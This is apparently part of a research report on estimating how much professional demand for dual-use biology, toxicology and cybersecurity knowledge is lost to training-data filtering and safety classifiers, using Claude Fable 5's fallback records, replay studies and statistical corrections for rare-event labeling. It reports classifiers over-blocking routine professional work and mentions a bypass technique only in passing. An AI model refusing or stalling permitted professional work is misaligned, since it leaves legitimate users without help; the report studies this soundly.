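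Replaying only the questions that failed in the logs would save money, but it would be a mistake. If those were the 96 that the filtered model got wrong, the developer would see the 52 that the unfiltered model answered correctly but not the 16 that only the filtered model answered correctly, and so would have no sign that luck was inflating the result.

Replay works best for a user's opening question. Later messages respond to what the original model wrote, so they may make no sense after a different answer. Potts and Sudhof replayed only single-message conversations for this reason. A developer that does the same would miss gaps that appear only after several exchanges, when a professional has moved from the textbook mechanism to the difficult part of a case.

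### Who has a matched pair

Most of the matched pairs that researchers have trained are small models. O'Brien and colleagues released theirs publicly so that others could study the effects of removing data, and anyone with suitable hardware could replay questions on them. The models have no training as chatbots, so a team would first have to give both the same training in answering questions. They also contain little knowledge. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on a four-option test of threat-related biology, on which always picking the longest option scores 46%.

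A weak pair of models can hide the effect of filtering. If the unfiltered model fails 300 of 400 professional questions, only the other 100 can show a loss, so the measured difference can't exceed 25 percentage points. A frontier model that could have answered many of those 300 questions could lose far more. A replay on small models is useful for testing the procedure and finding the topics most affected, but its result shouldn't be used as g for a commercial product.

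A production model usually has no unfiltered counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues point to Evo 2, a biology model whose training data excluded certain viral genomes. Later training on those genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities, but nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter. The previous version of a commercial chatbot isn't a good substitute, because a new version differs in size, data and training as well as filtering.

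The switchable modules that Roland and colleagues propose could reduce the compute needed to produce a matched pair of models. During training, their method directs most of what the model learns from, say, virology papers into a small separate module. The model with the module switched off closely approximates one trained without those papers, and switching it on gives the unfiltered counterpart. For five combinations of subjects, this took a fifth as much compute as training five models. In a test on children's stories, the model did almost as well as separately trained models on the topics it was meant to keep, and about as badly on the topics it was meant to lose.

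The scores measure how well the models predicted text, which is only indirect evidence of how they would answer a toxicologist. The developer also has to choose the modules before training starts, so the method can't supply a counterpart for a model already in use. But a developer that adopted it to give trusted users more access would also have what it needs for paired replay, with almost no extra work.

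### Replaying private questions

Replay uses private questions in a way that the people who asked them didn't expect. A toxicologist who asked about a patient may not want the message sent to an experimental model and then shown to an outside expert. Removing the patient's name may not be enough in a small profession, because a colleague could recognize an unusual poisoning from the dose and the date. Security staff may have pasted in details of a flaw that their client hasn't fixed. The unfiltered model's answers are also sensitive, since they may contain the material that the developer wanted to withhold.

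A developer could reduce the exposure by automating the whole process, so that nobody reads the questions or answers and the only output is the four counts in the table. But the developer would again have to find an automated grader that knows the subject. Asking users for permission solves both problems, though it produces a smaller and less representative sample.

### Questions written from cluster descriptions

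Another option is to write new questions that resemble the real ones. The developer clusters the domain's conversations and gives toxicologists each cluster's title and summary. The toxicologists write perhaps ten questions per cluster, with reference answers, and the analyst weights the results by cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues had a model write their artificial test conversations, but a study of knowledge gaps needs human experts because a filtered model may not write questions about things it never learned.

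Users' private messages stay in the log, so the developer can show the questions to graders, share them with outside researchers and reuse them on the next model. The reference answers also make automated grading more practical.

The main information lost is how difficult the questions were. A cluster called "Explain how poisons and overdoses affect the body" might contain both basic and very specialized questions, and the title doesn't show the mix. Suppose 80% of the professionals' questions in it are basic, with a gap rate of 2%, and 20% are specialized, with a gap rate of 42%. The true rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%. A writer who produces only basic questions will get 2%, and one who writes equal numbers of basic and specialized questions will get 22%. The mix of questions can therefore cause more error than sampling does, and writing more questions in the same mix won't correct it.

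Clio's privacy rules make the mix of real questions harder to recover, because the summaries omit names that may have made a question difficult and any detail that could identify a small organization, such as a business with 15 employees. Made-up questions also tend to be tidier than real ones, which can contain typos, half-remembered facts and pasted laboratory results.

Adding a facet for difficulty would recover some of this information. A model could rate each real question as basic, intermediate or specialized, and the developer could report the share of questions at each level within a cluster, if the groups were large enough. A model can rate a question without being able to answer it, although a filtered model might still misjudge which questions are hard.

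The toxicologists could check the written questions against a small set of real ones from consenting users. If the filtered model fails 24% of the real questions and 12% of the written ones, the written set is probably too easy. They can revise it until both models' failure rates roughly match those on the real questions. They should hold back some real questions for a final comparison, because a set adjusted to match one sample may not match another.

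## What refusal and fallback records can show

Paired replay and expert grading would be new work for a developer, but records of blocked requests already exist. These records come closest to a measured count of demand for dual-use knowledge, although they count blocks rather than knowledge gaps. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

### Fable 5 from launch to version 5.2

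Anthropic launched the model on June 9 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). A request that triggered a classifier went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of bioweapons questions. The company was no longer sure that was enough, so most biology and chemistry requests now fell back to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback in any of the three areas.

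Outside testers measured more directly how much the block covers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.

The Vals AI result measures the chance of a block once someone raises the subject, while the company's 5% also depends on how often people raise it. Together they give a rough upper limit on p, which none of the usage studies provides. If the classifier caught nearly every biology request, biology of any kind, including toxicology and virology, came up in fewer than about 5% of Fable sessions. This limit is uncertain because real questions often don't state their subject as plainly as test questions do. If the classifier caught only half of the sessions that involved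 biology, the limit would be 10%.

Users complained from the start. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine incident response and basic forensic work. In *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Constantin (2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke and mentions sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. Such complaints are good evidence of which kinds of work the safeguards interrupted but poor evidence of how often, because people rarely post about sessions that go smoothly.

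The records also have a break, because a US export-control directive of June 12 interrupted access to the model. Anthropic restored access with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked a reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases. The mix of fallbacks therefore probably shifted toward cybersecurity before the company loosened any biology restrictions.

That loosening came in August, after Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. On August 7, it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms and classroom biology now mostly get through, and so do more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, the newer Opus 5, as do some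 harmless requests that are close enough to harmful ones that the company blocks them as a precaution.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic kept sending life sciences research and development queries to its Opus models, but told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from allowing searches for software vulnerabilities. An analyst who used interventions to measure demand would conclude that interest in vulnerabilities had fallen, just when the model had become more useful for finding them. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says the model's cybersecurity classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, so two current models would give different counts for the same users.

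The help page that now covers Fable 5.2 describes the biology block a little differently. Anthropic writes that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries may fall back, which implies that some don't, and it advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. The only biology classifier update on the page is the one from August, so the boundary in biology has probably stayed about the same.

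### What the remaining 15% can mean

If the August classifier removed 85% of the biology fallbacks that occurred under the June one and still catches dual-use requests, then professionals' dual-use requests must be among the 15% that remain. That 15% also includes dual-use questions from students and novelists, harmful requests, and harmless ones blocked as a precaution. Professionals' dual-use requests therefore account for at most 15% of the original fallbacks, and probably much less.

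The argument depends on how many of the professionals' requests the new classifier still catches. Let F be the number of original biology fallbacks, H the number of those that were dual-use requests from professionals, and s the share of H that still falls back. The requests that still fall back can't outnumber all the remaining fallbacks, so

s × H ≤ 0.15 × F, which gives H / F ≤ 0.15 / s

With s = 1 the ceiling is 15%. If the new classifier lets a fifth of these requests through, s is 0.8 and the ceiling rises to about 19%. At s = 0.5 it is 30%.

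For the poison-center toxicologist, s may be well below 1. A question about why atropine doesn't restore muscle strength is both toxicology, which Anthropic says it still blocks, and a clinical task, which Anthropic says it now supports more. If the August classifier lets such questions through, they are among the 850 fallbacks that disappeared, even though a study of D would need to count them. The ceiling covers whatever Anthropic's rules classify as dual-use, and those rules classify by risk.

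The argument also depends on how the company measured the 85%. It works if the company ran both classifiers on the same traffic. If it compared July's fallbacks with August's, some of the drop could have come from biologists giving up on the model. If it used test questions, the figure would depend on how many of them were easy.

A bigger problem is that Anthropic changed its description of the 85% reduction. In August, it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, it said that the safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Under the September wording, the 15% ceiling no longer applies. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 original fallbacks were benign elementary questions. An 85% cut removes 510 of them and leaves 490 fallbacks in all. Of these, 400 were outside that category, and professionals could account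 for all 400.

Both statements could be true only if benign elementary questions made up nearly all of the original fallbacks. If each figure is right to within 2.5 percentage points and the update let no other requests through, those questions must have been at least 82.5 / 87.5, or 94%, of the total, leaving at most 6% for all other requests, including those from professionals. However, the September post presents its figure as something the company had "recently shared", so it is more likely a loose restatement of the August number than a second measurement. The 15% ceiling should therefore be stated as conditional on the August wording being accurate.

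Under that condition, one can try to estimate a ceiling for all Fable use. Fewer than 5% of sessions had any fallback at launch, and 15% of 5% is 0.75%. However, the 5% is a share of sessions while the 15% is a share of fallbacks, and a session can contain several fallbacks. If sessions with benign fallbacks had three each and the other affected sessions had one each, the 1,000 fallbacks would come from about 283 benign sessions and 150 others. The others would then be 35% of the affected sessions, and the ceiling would be about 1.7% of all sessions.

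Even the lower figure, 0.75%, is a loose upper bound. In a month with 10 million sessions, it equals 75,000 sessions, or 25 times the 3,000 professional conversations in the invented example. It might rule out a claim that one session in 20 is a professional's dual-use query, but a developer couldn't use it to determine whether a remedy for toxicologists would serve hundreds of people or tens of thousands.

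### Checking flags against a second judgment

A developer can lower the ceiling by looking at what the remaining fallbacks contain, and Anthropic did something similar with its older safety classifiers. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues compared classifier flags on 500,000 chats with Clio's concern score, a 1-to-5 rating of how harmful each chat looks. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

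The disagreements between the classifiers and the model were more useful than the correlation. Some of the chats that the classifiers had flagged but the model rated unremarkable were ordinary programming questions that touched on security. Lee complained of the same kind of error in 2026, but the comparison revealed it without relying on complaints.

The comparison would work less well for toxicology. It exposes a false alarm only when the second model gives the flagged chat a low concern score, and a legitimate question about nerve agents may get both a flag and a high score. Suppose toxicologists have 100 legitimate chats, the classifier flags 90 of them, and the model gives 80 of those 90 a high concern score. The comparison would reveal 10 of the 90 mistakes. The other 80 would count as agreement and make the correlation look better.

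For this purpose, a developer would do better to classify chats by subject than by how worrying they look. It could take the 150 remaining fallbacks in every 1,000, label each by subject and by the user's apparent profession, and report the groups that are large enough. This would replace the ceiling with an estimate, though the estimate would have the weaknesses of any profession label. Anthropic has the logs and the tool to do this, at least for the accounts whose conversations it keeps.

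### Blocks without gaps, and gaps without blocks

Fallbacks are weak evidence about g, however finely a developer divides them. Anthropic blocks biology questions on Fable 5 because the model knows so much biology. The company says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. When the toxicologist's question falls back to Opus 5, which correctly explains that the agent disables an enzyme, the log records a fallback even though the toxicologist has lost little. A filtered model with no classifier would give the toxicologist a false answer, and the log would show no block.

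The two records may even move in opposite directions. A developer that removes virology from the training data has less reason to run a virology classifier. If it switches the classifier off, blocks fall to zero just as knowledge gaps begin, and anyone using blocks to measure lost access would mistakenly report an improvement.

Fallback counts are also hard to use as a measure of how many questions people ask. According to Anthropic's help page, a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back, and switching back can trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the chat. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger them. The cases below are invented but follow these rules.

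| What the toxicologist does | Fallbacks | Questions about toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Asks five questions in one chat and stays on Opus after the first | 1 | 5 |
| Asks one question, then switches back to Fable twice to plan a rota, triggering the block each time | 3 | 1 |
| Has Fable shorten an email with a poisoning report attached | 1 | 0 |
| Starts on Opus 5 because Fable blocks toxicology | 0 | 1 |

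The last row is the most damaging because the company's own advice steers professional biologists there. Others may stop asking, so no record of blocks includes them.

Anyone who turns off automatic switching gets a paused conversation instead of a fallback. On the API, a blocked request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback, so an analyst who counted only answers from Opus would miss all blocked requests from customers without one. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge may discourage users who pay by the token from trying again. It should also help an analyst, because billing by classifier requires a record of which classifier blocked each request.

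For a few months, these records probably covered more professionals than the usage studies do. At launch, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Hospitals and security firms that normally insist on zero retention had to accept this or do without the models. The company promised to use the data only for safety, which it said included reducing false positives, and counting wrongly blocked professionals is close to that use. Since September, eligible business customers have again been able to use Fable models with zero retention, so later logs will leave out many of these customers.

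### Counting without blocking

A developer can run the classifier on traffic without blocking anything, count how often it fires, and let the model answer. Users see no change, so they have no reason to reword their questions, switch models or leave, and most of the discrepancies in the table disappear.

Much of the necessary technology already exists. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity safeguard on Opus 5. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a second model for judgment. If the second model clears a flagged request, the request goes through normally, so a developer could count flags that don't lead to a block. Opus 5 doesn't send biology questions to another model, so it is a good place to count them without affecting responses. Toxicologists whom Fable turns away are likely to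 use Opus 5 instead.

Developers can also estimate very small shares of traffic. Fortune reported that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard, invisible to users, on AI-development requests, and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is less than a third of the 0.1% assumed for toxicology in the invented example. A share that small is hard to estimate without some way of recognizing such requests in traffic. The same kind of count for toxicology would give p directly.

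A two-stage counter could do this cheaply. Suppose a probe reads all 10 million conversations in the invented month and flags 50,000, and a stronger model confirms that 9,000 of them concern toxicology. The developer also sends the stronger model a random 1% of the unflagged conversations, about 99,500, and it finds 10 that the probe missed. Each of those represents 100 others, so the estimate is

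9,000 + 10 × 100 = 10,000 conversations, or p = 0.1%

The stronger model has read about 150,000 conversations instead of 10 million. The number of cases found in a sample varies by chance. A count of 10 has a standard error of about √10, or 3.2, so the estimate could be off by roughly 600 either way at the 95% level. Any mistakes by the stronger model would add to that error.

The counter should use a separate classifier, because a developer trains the safety classifier to find requests it should stop. Since the August rewrite, Fable's safety classifier no longer flags a wide range of benign biology, and a counter for professional demand needs to include some of that material, such as the clinical questions. A developer could train a second classifier to identify conversations about how toxins act, and leave it unchanged while adjusting the one that blocks requests. An unchanged counter would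 show whether demand had changed between June and December, which Fable's fallback figures can't do because the rules changed at least once in that period.

An old blocking classifier is worth keeping for the same reason. If Anthropic ran the June and August versions silently on the same week of traffic, it could count exactly how many requests each one catches. It could then determine whether the 85% applies to all biology fallbacks or only to elementary ones, and how many toxicology questions got through along with the benign ones. For members of its verification programs, Anthropic could run the ordinary classifier silently to see how often it would have blocked a verified professional.

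A silent counter can also work where no logs are kept. A developer could run it while the model is answering, add to a total, and keep nothing else. Customers with zero retention might accept that, although their contracts would have to allow it. Their conversations would still be missing from any step that requires stored text, such as labeling professions or replaying questions.

People may reasonably dislike being counted by a system they can't see. Anthropic's current help page lists a narrow set of AI-development requests among those that fall back visibly, so the company seems to have moved away from hiding at least some of that safeguard. A counter is easier to defend than a hidden safeguard because it doesn't change any answers, and a developer can disclose it without making it much less effective. The greater risk is in what the developer stores. Flagging accounts creates a list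 of people who ask about poisons, which an investigator or a thief could treat as a list of suspects. The developer can avoid this by adding each flag to a total and then discarding it, but then can't tell whether one toxicologist asked 300 questions or 300 toxicologists asked one each.

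## Correcting counts for labeling errors and missing users

When a topic is rare, even a very accurate labeler can produce more false alarms than correct matches. Suppose a developer runs a labeler over one million chats to find those in which a professional seeks dual-use knowledge, and 500 of the chats (0.05%) are true cases. The labeler catches 90% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 99.5% of the other chats (its specificity). These figures are invented, as are the others in this section unless a source is named.

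The labeler catches 450 of the 500 real cases but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,500 chats, or about 5,000. The raw count is therefore about 5,450, nearly eleven times the true number, and only 8% of the flagged chats are real cases.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The labeler is right about 99.5% of chats, but a labeler that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, raise this objection to an EU rule that makes social media platforms report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They recommend reporting sensitivity together with precision, the share of flags that are correct (8% here).

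Companies already publish figures this small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly. Sharma and colleagues report that in 0.048% of Claude conversations a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. The rate corresponds to about 720 of their 1.5 million conversations, and a labeler that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would produce 300 of those.

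### Correcting the total

An analyst who knows the labeler's error rates can work backward from the raw count. The observed share of flagged chats has two parts, true cases caught and other chats wrongly flagged:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct disease counts from imperfect tests:

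true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the observed share is 0.54475%, so

(0.0054475 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0004475 / 0.895 = 0.0005

which is the correct 0.05%. The correction recovers the total without showing which of the flagged chats are real. It breaks down if the labeler flags true cases and other chats at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out.

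But the analyst has to know the specificity almost exactly for this correction to work. Suppose the analyst assumes 99.5% but the true figure is 99.6%. The labeler then raises about 4,000 false alarms and flags about 4,450 chats in all, fewer than the 5,000 false alarms the analyst expects, so the formula gives −0.06%, or about −620 cases. If the true specificity is 99.4%, the formula gives about 1,620 cases, more than three times the true number. Errors in sensitivity matter far less. If the labeler catches 80% of true cases instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate only falls from 500 to 444.

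Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often gives negative results on COVID-19 surveys, and that its users wrongly treat the test's accuracy as known. Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. This is reasonable as arithmetic, but a reader could take the zero as evidence that no professional asked, when it shows only that the false alarms were too numerous, or too poorly measured, to distinguish the real cases from them.

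No correction helps when a labeler flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that was meant to catch failures by customer-service agents but reported none in one batch, so the formula had nothing to correct. A study of g would have the same problem if a filtered grader accepted a filtered model's false answers.

### How many labels the correction needs

Analysts estimate specificity by having people label chats and comparing their labels with the machine's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, find that about 200 human labels can be enough in an example where the machine flags 30% of items and the analyst accepts an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide would be useless here, because it is 200 times the share being measured.

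Even the modest aim of estimating the 500 in the rare case to within 250 either way, at 95% confidence, would require knowing the specificity to within about 0.02 percentage points. That takes roughly 380,000 hand-labeled chats.

Using human labels alone would take far less work than correcting the machine count. If people labeled a random sample of 31,000 chats, they would find about 15 true cases, giving a count accurate to within about plus or minus 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected machine count beats human labels alone, and this example misses it by a factor of about 12. Their own tests were less extreme, but on one benchmark none of the seven AI judges met the condition either.

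Reading 31,000 chats at one minute each would take more than 500 hours, and the users would have to consent.

### Choosing which chats to label

A developer can get a similar interval from about a third as many labels by drawing them mostly from the flagged chats, which are only 0.5% of the log but contain 90% of the cases. If experts label 1,000 of the 5,450 flagged chats, they will find about 83 real cases. Scaled up to all the flagged chats, that gives about 450 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 370 to 530.

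The remaining 50 cases, which the labeler missed, are scattered among about 994,500 unflagged chats. If experts label 10,000 of those chats, they have a 60% chance of finding no missed cases. If they find none, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that missed cases make up no more than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged chats, or about 300 in total. The full range is then 370 to 830, based on 11,000 labels. If the experts find one missed case, the upper end rises to about 1,100.

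The unflagged chats therefore take most of the effort and still cause most of the uncertainty. Wei and colleagues recommend sorting content by a classifier's score and sampling more heavily where the score is high, because a chat that the labeler almost flagged is more likely to be a missed case than one with a low score. This reduces the labeling needed, but the analyst still has to label some low-scoring chats to check for missed cases rather than assume there are none.

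The analyst has to weight each group by its size, whatever the sampling design. A simple average of the 11,000 labels would put the share of true cases at about 0.75%, 15 times the real figure, because the experts deliberately oversampled the groups where true cases were more common.

A second, stricter labeler can remove most of the false alarms from the flagged group. If it rereads the 5,450 flagged chats, keeps 95% of the real cases and rejects 98% of the false alarms, about 430 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 8% to 81%. The analyst can then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula within the flagged group alone, where the calculation no longer depends on the first labeler's specificity. If the second labeler actually rejects 97% of false alarms instead of 98%, the estimate is off by about 54 cases. By comparison, an error of only 0.1 percentage points in the first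 labeler's specificity moved the estimate by about 1,100 cases.

The analyst has to measure the second labeler's specificity on chats that the first one flagged, because those are the confusing ones. A model that never mislabels a recipe as toxicology may still mislabel a crime novelist's questions. The analyst can use the 1,000 flagged chats that experts have already labeled, since about 917 of them are false alarms.

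The closest real example comes from road safety. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of a pregnant person, which appeared in about one report in 1,000. Keyword patterns flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. Rafe and Das also ran the model on 499,306 unflagged reports to estimate how many the keywords had missed. People then labeled a sample of the reports the model had classified, without seeing its answers. Measured against their labels, the model had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100.0%. The corrected total was 5,467, with an interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

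That interval, about 2.5% either way, is much narrower than any interval in the chat example. Checking whether a police report mentions a pregnancy is simpler than identifying "a professional seeking dual-use knowledge", which requires a judgment about who is writing and why. But the design would still apply to chats, especially the use of a model to read half a million unflagged records, which is too many for a team of toxicologists to read.

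Human labels contain errors too. People tend to miss more positives when positives are rare, a bias Epping and Caplin (2026) study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Experts who read thousands of unflagged chats with perhaps one true case among them are in that situation. Epping and Caplin recommend changing how often positives appear in the practice items on which labelers get feedback, and asking labelers for probabilities instead of a yes or no. Experts may also disagree about what counts as a positive. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI's mental health work, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A study that needs experts to judge answers as well as topics should therefore have at least two of them label each chat.

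### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference offers another way to use a few human labels with many machine ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

machine share in all chats + average of (human label − machine label) in the hand-labeled chats

where each label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The second term measures how far the machine is off on average and removes that error. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the machine's labels are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, and the analyst doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

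For a rare topic, the simple form is still very imprecise. A random sample of 31,000 hand-labeled chats would contain about 155 false alarms, give or take 24 by chance. Those 24 amount to 0.08% of the sample, more than the 0.05% that the analyst is trying to measure. The simple form would need about 310,000 hand labels to match the accuracy of 31,000 hand labels used without the machine. Rogan–Gladen would need 380,000, which is consistent with the proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the simple form is always the more precise of the two.

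A tuned version multiplies the machine labels by a weight, which the analyst chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the example, the best weight is about 0.08 because roughly 8% of flagged cases are real. As a rule of thumb, tuning reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to R², the squared correlation between the machine's labels and the true ones (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). The paper also shows how to calculate R² from sensitivity, specificity and the true share. For the first labeler, R² is 0.07, so tuning reduces the 31,000 labels by only 7%. For the two labelers together, R² is 0.69, and about 9,400 labels would be enough.

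The stricter labeler therefore matters far more than the choice of formula. But 9,400 random chats would contain only about five true cases, too few for the usual interval formulas to be reliable.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) show how estimates of a rare event's rate can go wrong. They tested several methods on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, a random sample would include about six frauds on average. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92% of the time with random sampling, but only 63% to 82% of the time when a model chose which transactions to label.

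Letting the model choose which cases people label is otherwise sensible. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes collecting human labels where the model is uncertain and using its predictions where it is confident. Wu and colleagues suspect that the failure came from frauds that the model confidently missed. It gave 39 of the 223 a probability below 1%, so it rarely sent them for labeling, and a sample without them produced an estimate that was too low, with an interval that was too narrow. Toxicologists' questions that a labeler confidently classified as houseplant care would have the same effect. A dual-use study should therefore select a large part of its sample at random, and its intervals should be relied on only if the sample is expected to include at least about 15 true cases.

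Prediction-powered inference also requires the hand-labeled chats to have the same mix as the log. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased when true cases are more or less common in the labeled set than in the log, while Rogan–Gladen stays correct as long as the labeler's error rates are the same in both sets. If a developer's only labeled chats come from consenting members of a verification program, where most questions are professional, Rogan–Gladen is safer, provided the labeler is strict enough for it to work.

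### One user, many chats

Someone studying a virus may ask about it 200 times in a month. These repeats aren't a problem if the analyst samples chats at random and wants only that month's total. But a developer usually wants to estimate demand in general, including next month's, when that person may be on leave.

Suppose 300 of the 500 chats come from people who each asked once and the other 200 from a single virologist. An analyst who treats all 500 as independent events will report a range of about 456 to 544. The true uncertainty is much larger, because one person's decision to use the product accounts for 40% of the total.

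A cluster bootstrap handles this by resampling people instead of chats. It draws accounts at random from the log, with replacement, until it has as many as the log contains, then recalculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The virologist is absent from some draws and appears two or three times in others, so the range widens to roughly 270 to 920. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies this method to peer reviews. It resamples whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, and redraws the labeler's sensitivity and specificity each time so that the interval includes their uncertainty.

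The same caution applies to the labels used to measure errors. If 60 of the false alarms in the hand-labeled set come from one novelist's chats, they are closer to one repeated mistake than to 60 separate ones. An analyst who applies that error rate to a month after the novelist has finished the book will subtract too many false alarms.

### Professionals who aren't in the logs

A developer could label its logs perfectly and still miss most of the demand. Rafe and Das read the crash reports with nearly no errors, then used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers to expect in crashes. The reports mentioned at most 3.09% of that number in any year. Officers note a pregnancy when it matters at the scene, so the missing drivers weren't a random sample. The odds of a mention were about 22 times as high when the driver was injured.

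Chat logs have similar gaps. Some demand is displaced, meaning it goes to products the study doesn't cover. Professionals may use the business accounts that most published studies leave out, another developer's chatbot, or an open-weight model that a laboratory runs on its own computers. Other demand is suppressed, meaning professionals have learned not to ask any AI model because they expect a useless answer.

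Suppose a developer has corrected its labels and finds 1,000 professional questions about dual-use topics in a month. A survey suggests that its logs cover 40% of the profession's AI use, so the profession as a whole asked about 1,000 / 0.4 = 2,500. If professionals hold back between 20% and 50% of the questions they would otherwise ask, total demand lies between

2,500 / (1 − 0.2) = 3,125 and 2,500 / (1 − 0.5) = 5,000

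Both steps assume that the people outside the logs resemble those inside, which is doubtful for laboratories that insist on private systems.

Whether to include displaced demand depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A developer considering a remedy for its own filter should count its business customers, but should count questions to a competitor's model only if the filter drove the user there. A science ministry that wants to know how much the profession needs this knowledge should count everyone.

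Suppressed demand matters more than its size suggests. If one in ten of the 2,500 questions hits a knowledge gap, the model fails 250 times. Users hold back another 625 to 2,500 questions, and a filtered model would probably have failed more than a tenth of these, since people stopped asking because of earlier failures. D counts only conversations that took place, so it misses all of these failures. A developer could even lower D by making its model so poor at toxicology that toxicologists stopped using it.

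### Retries

Retries, by contrast, inflate the count because one need can produce several chats. If the 1,000 logged questions represent only 500 separate needs, the estimate falls from 3,125–5,000 to about 1,560–2,500.

People retry more often after a failure than after a success, so retries also inflate the gap rate, g. Suppose 100 professionals each have one question and the model fails 10 of them. If those 10 people each try three times without success, the log has 120 chats, 30 of them failures. The measured gap rate is then 25%, although only 10% of the needs went unmet.

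An analyst can reduce double counting by treating an account's chats on the same subject within a day or so as one need. That rule will sometimes merge chats about two patients with similar symptoms. It also won't catch the repeat when a toxicologist retries a question on a different company's chatbot.

The uncertainty grows quickly when several of these inputs are in doubt. All the ranges below start from the same 1,000 logged questions.

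| What is uncertain | Chats per need | Share of use covered | Share suppressed | Estimated needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 1 | 40% | 20–50% | 3,125–5,000 |
| Suppression and coverage | 1 | 25–60% | 20–50% | 2,083–8,000 |
| All three | 1–2 | 25–60% | 20–50% | 1,042–8,000 |

The last row spans almost a factor of eight, even though the developer knows the logged count exactly.

### Comparing use before and after a release

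A developer can observe suppression as it happens when it releases a new model. Suppose professional toxicology chats fall from 1,000 to 700 a month after it releases a more heavily filtered model, while ordinary pharmacology chats fall from 20,000 to 19,000. The pharmacology chats suggest a general decline of 5%, so without the added filtering the developer would expect about 950 toxicology chats. The shortfall of 250 chats, or 26% of the expected number, is an estimate of the demand lost because of the new model.

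This comparison works only if nothing else affected toxicology alone. Releases often include new safety classifiers as well as new training data, and analysts can't tell from a shortfall which of them drove users away. The method also measures only the change between the two months, so it misses anyone who had already given up on the previous model.

The labeler's accuracy may also change with the release. If it reads whole conversations, a new model's vague answers could make a chat's topic harder to identify. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 75% and the analyst kept using the old figure, the estimate would fall 17%, from 500 cases to 416, even though the true number had not changed.

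*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found much larger shifts in a related task, in which an AI judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In this case study, using the same error rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. A developer should therefore measure the labeler's errors separately for each model, or show the labeler only the user's messages.

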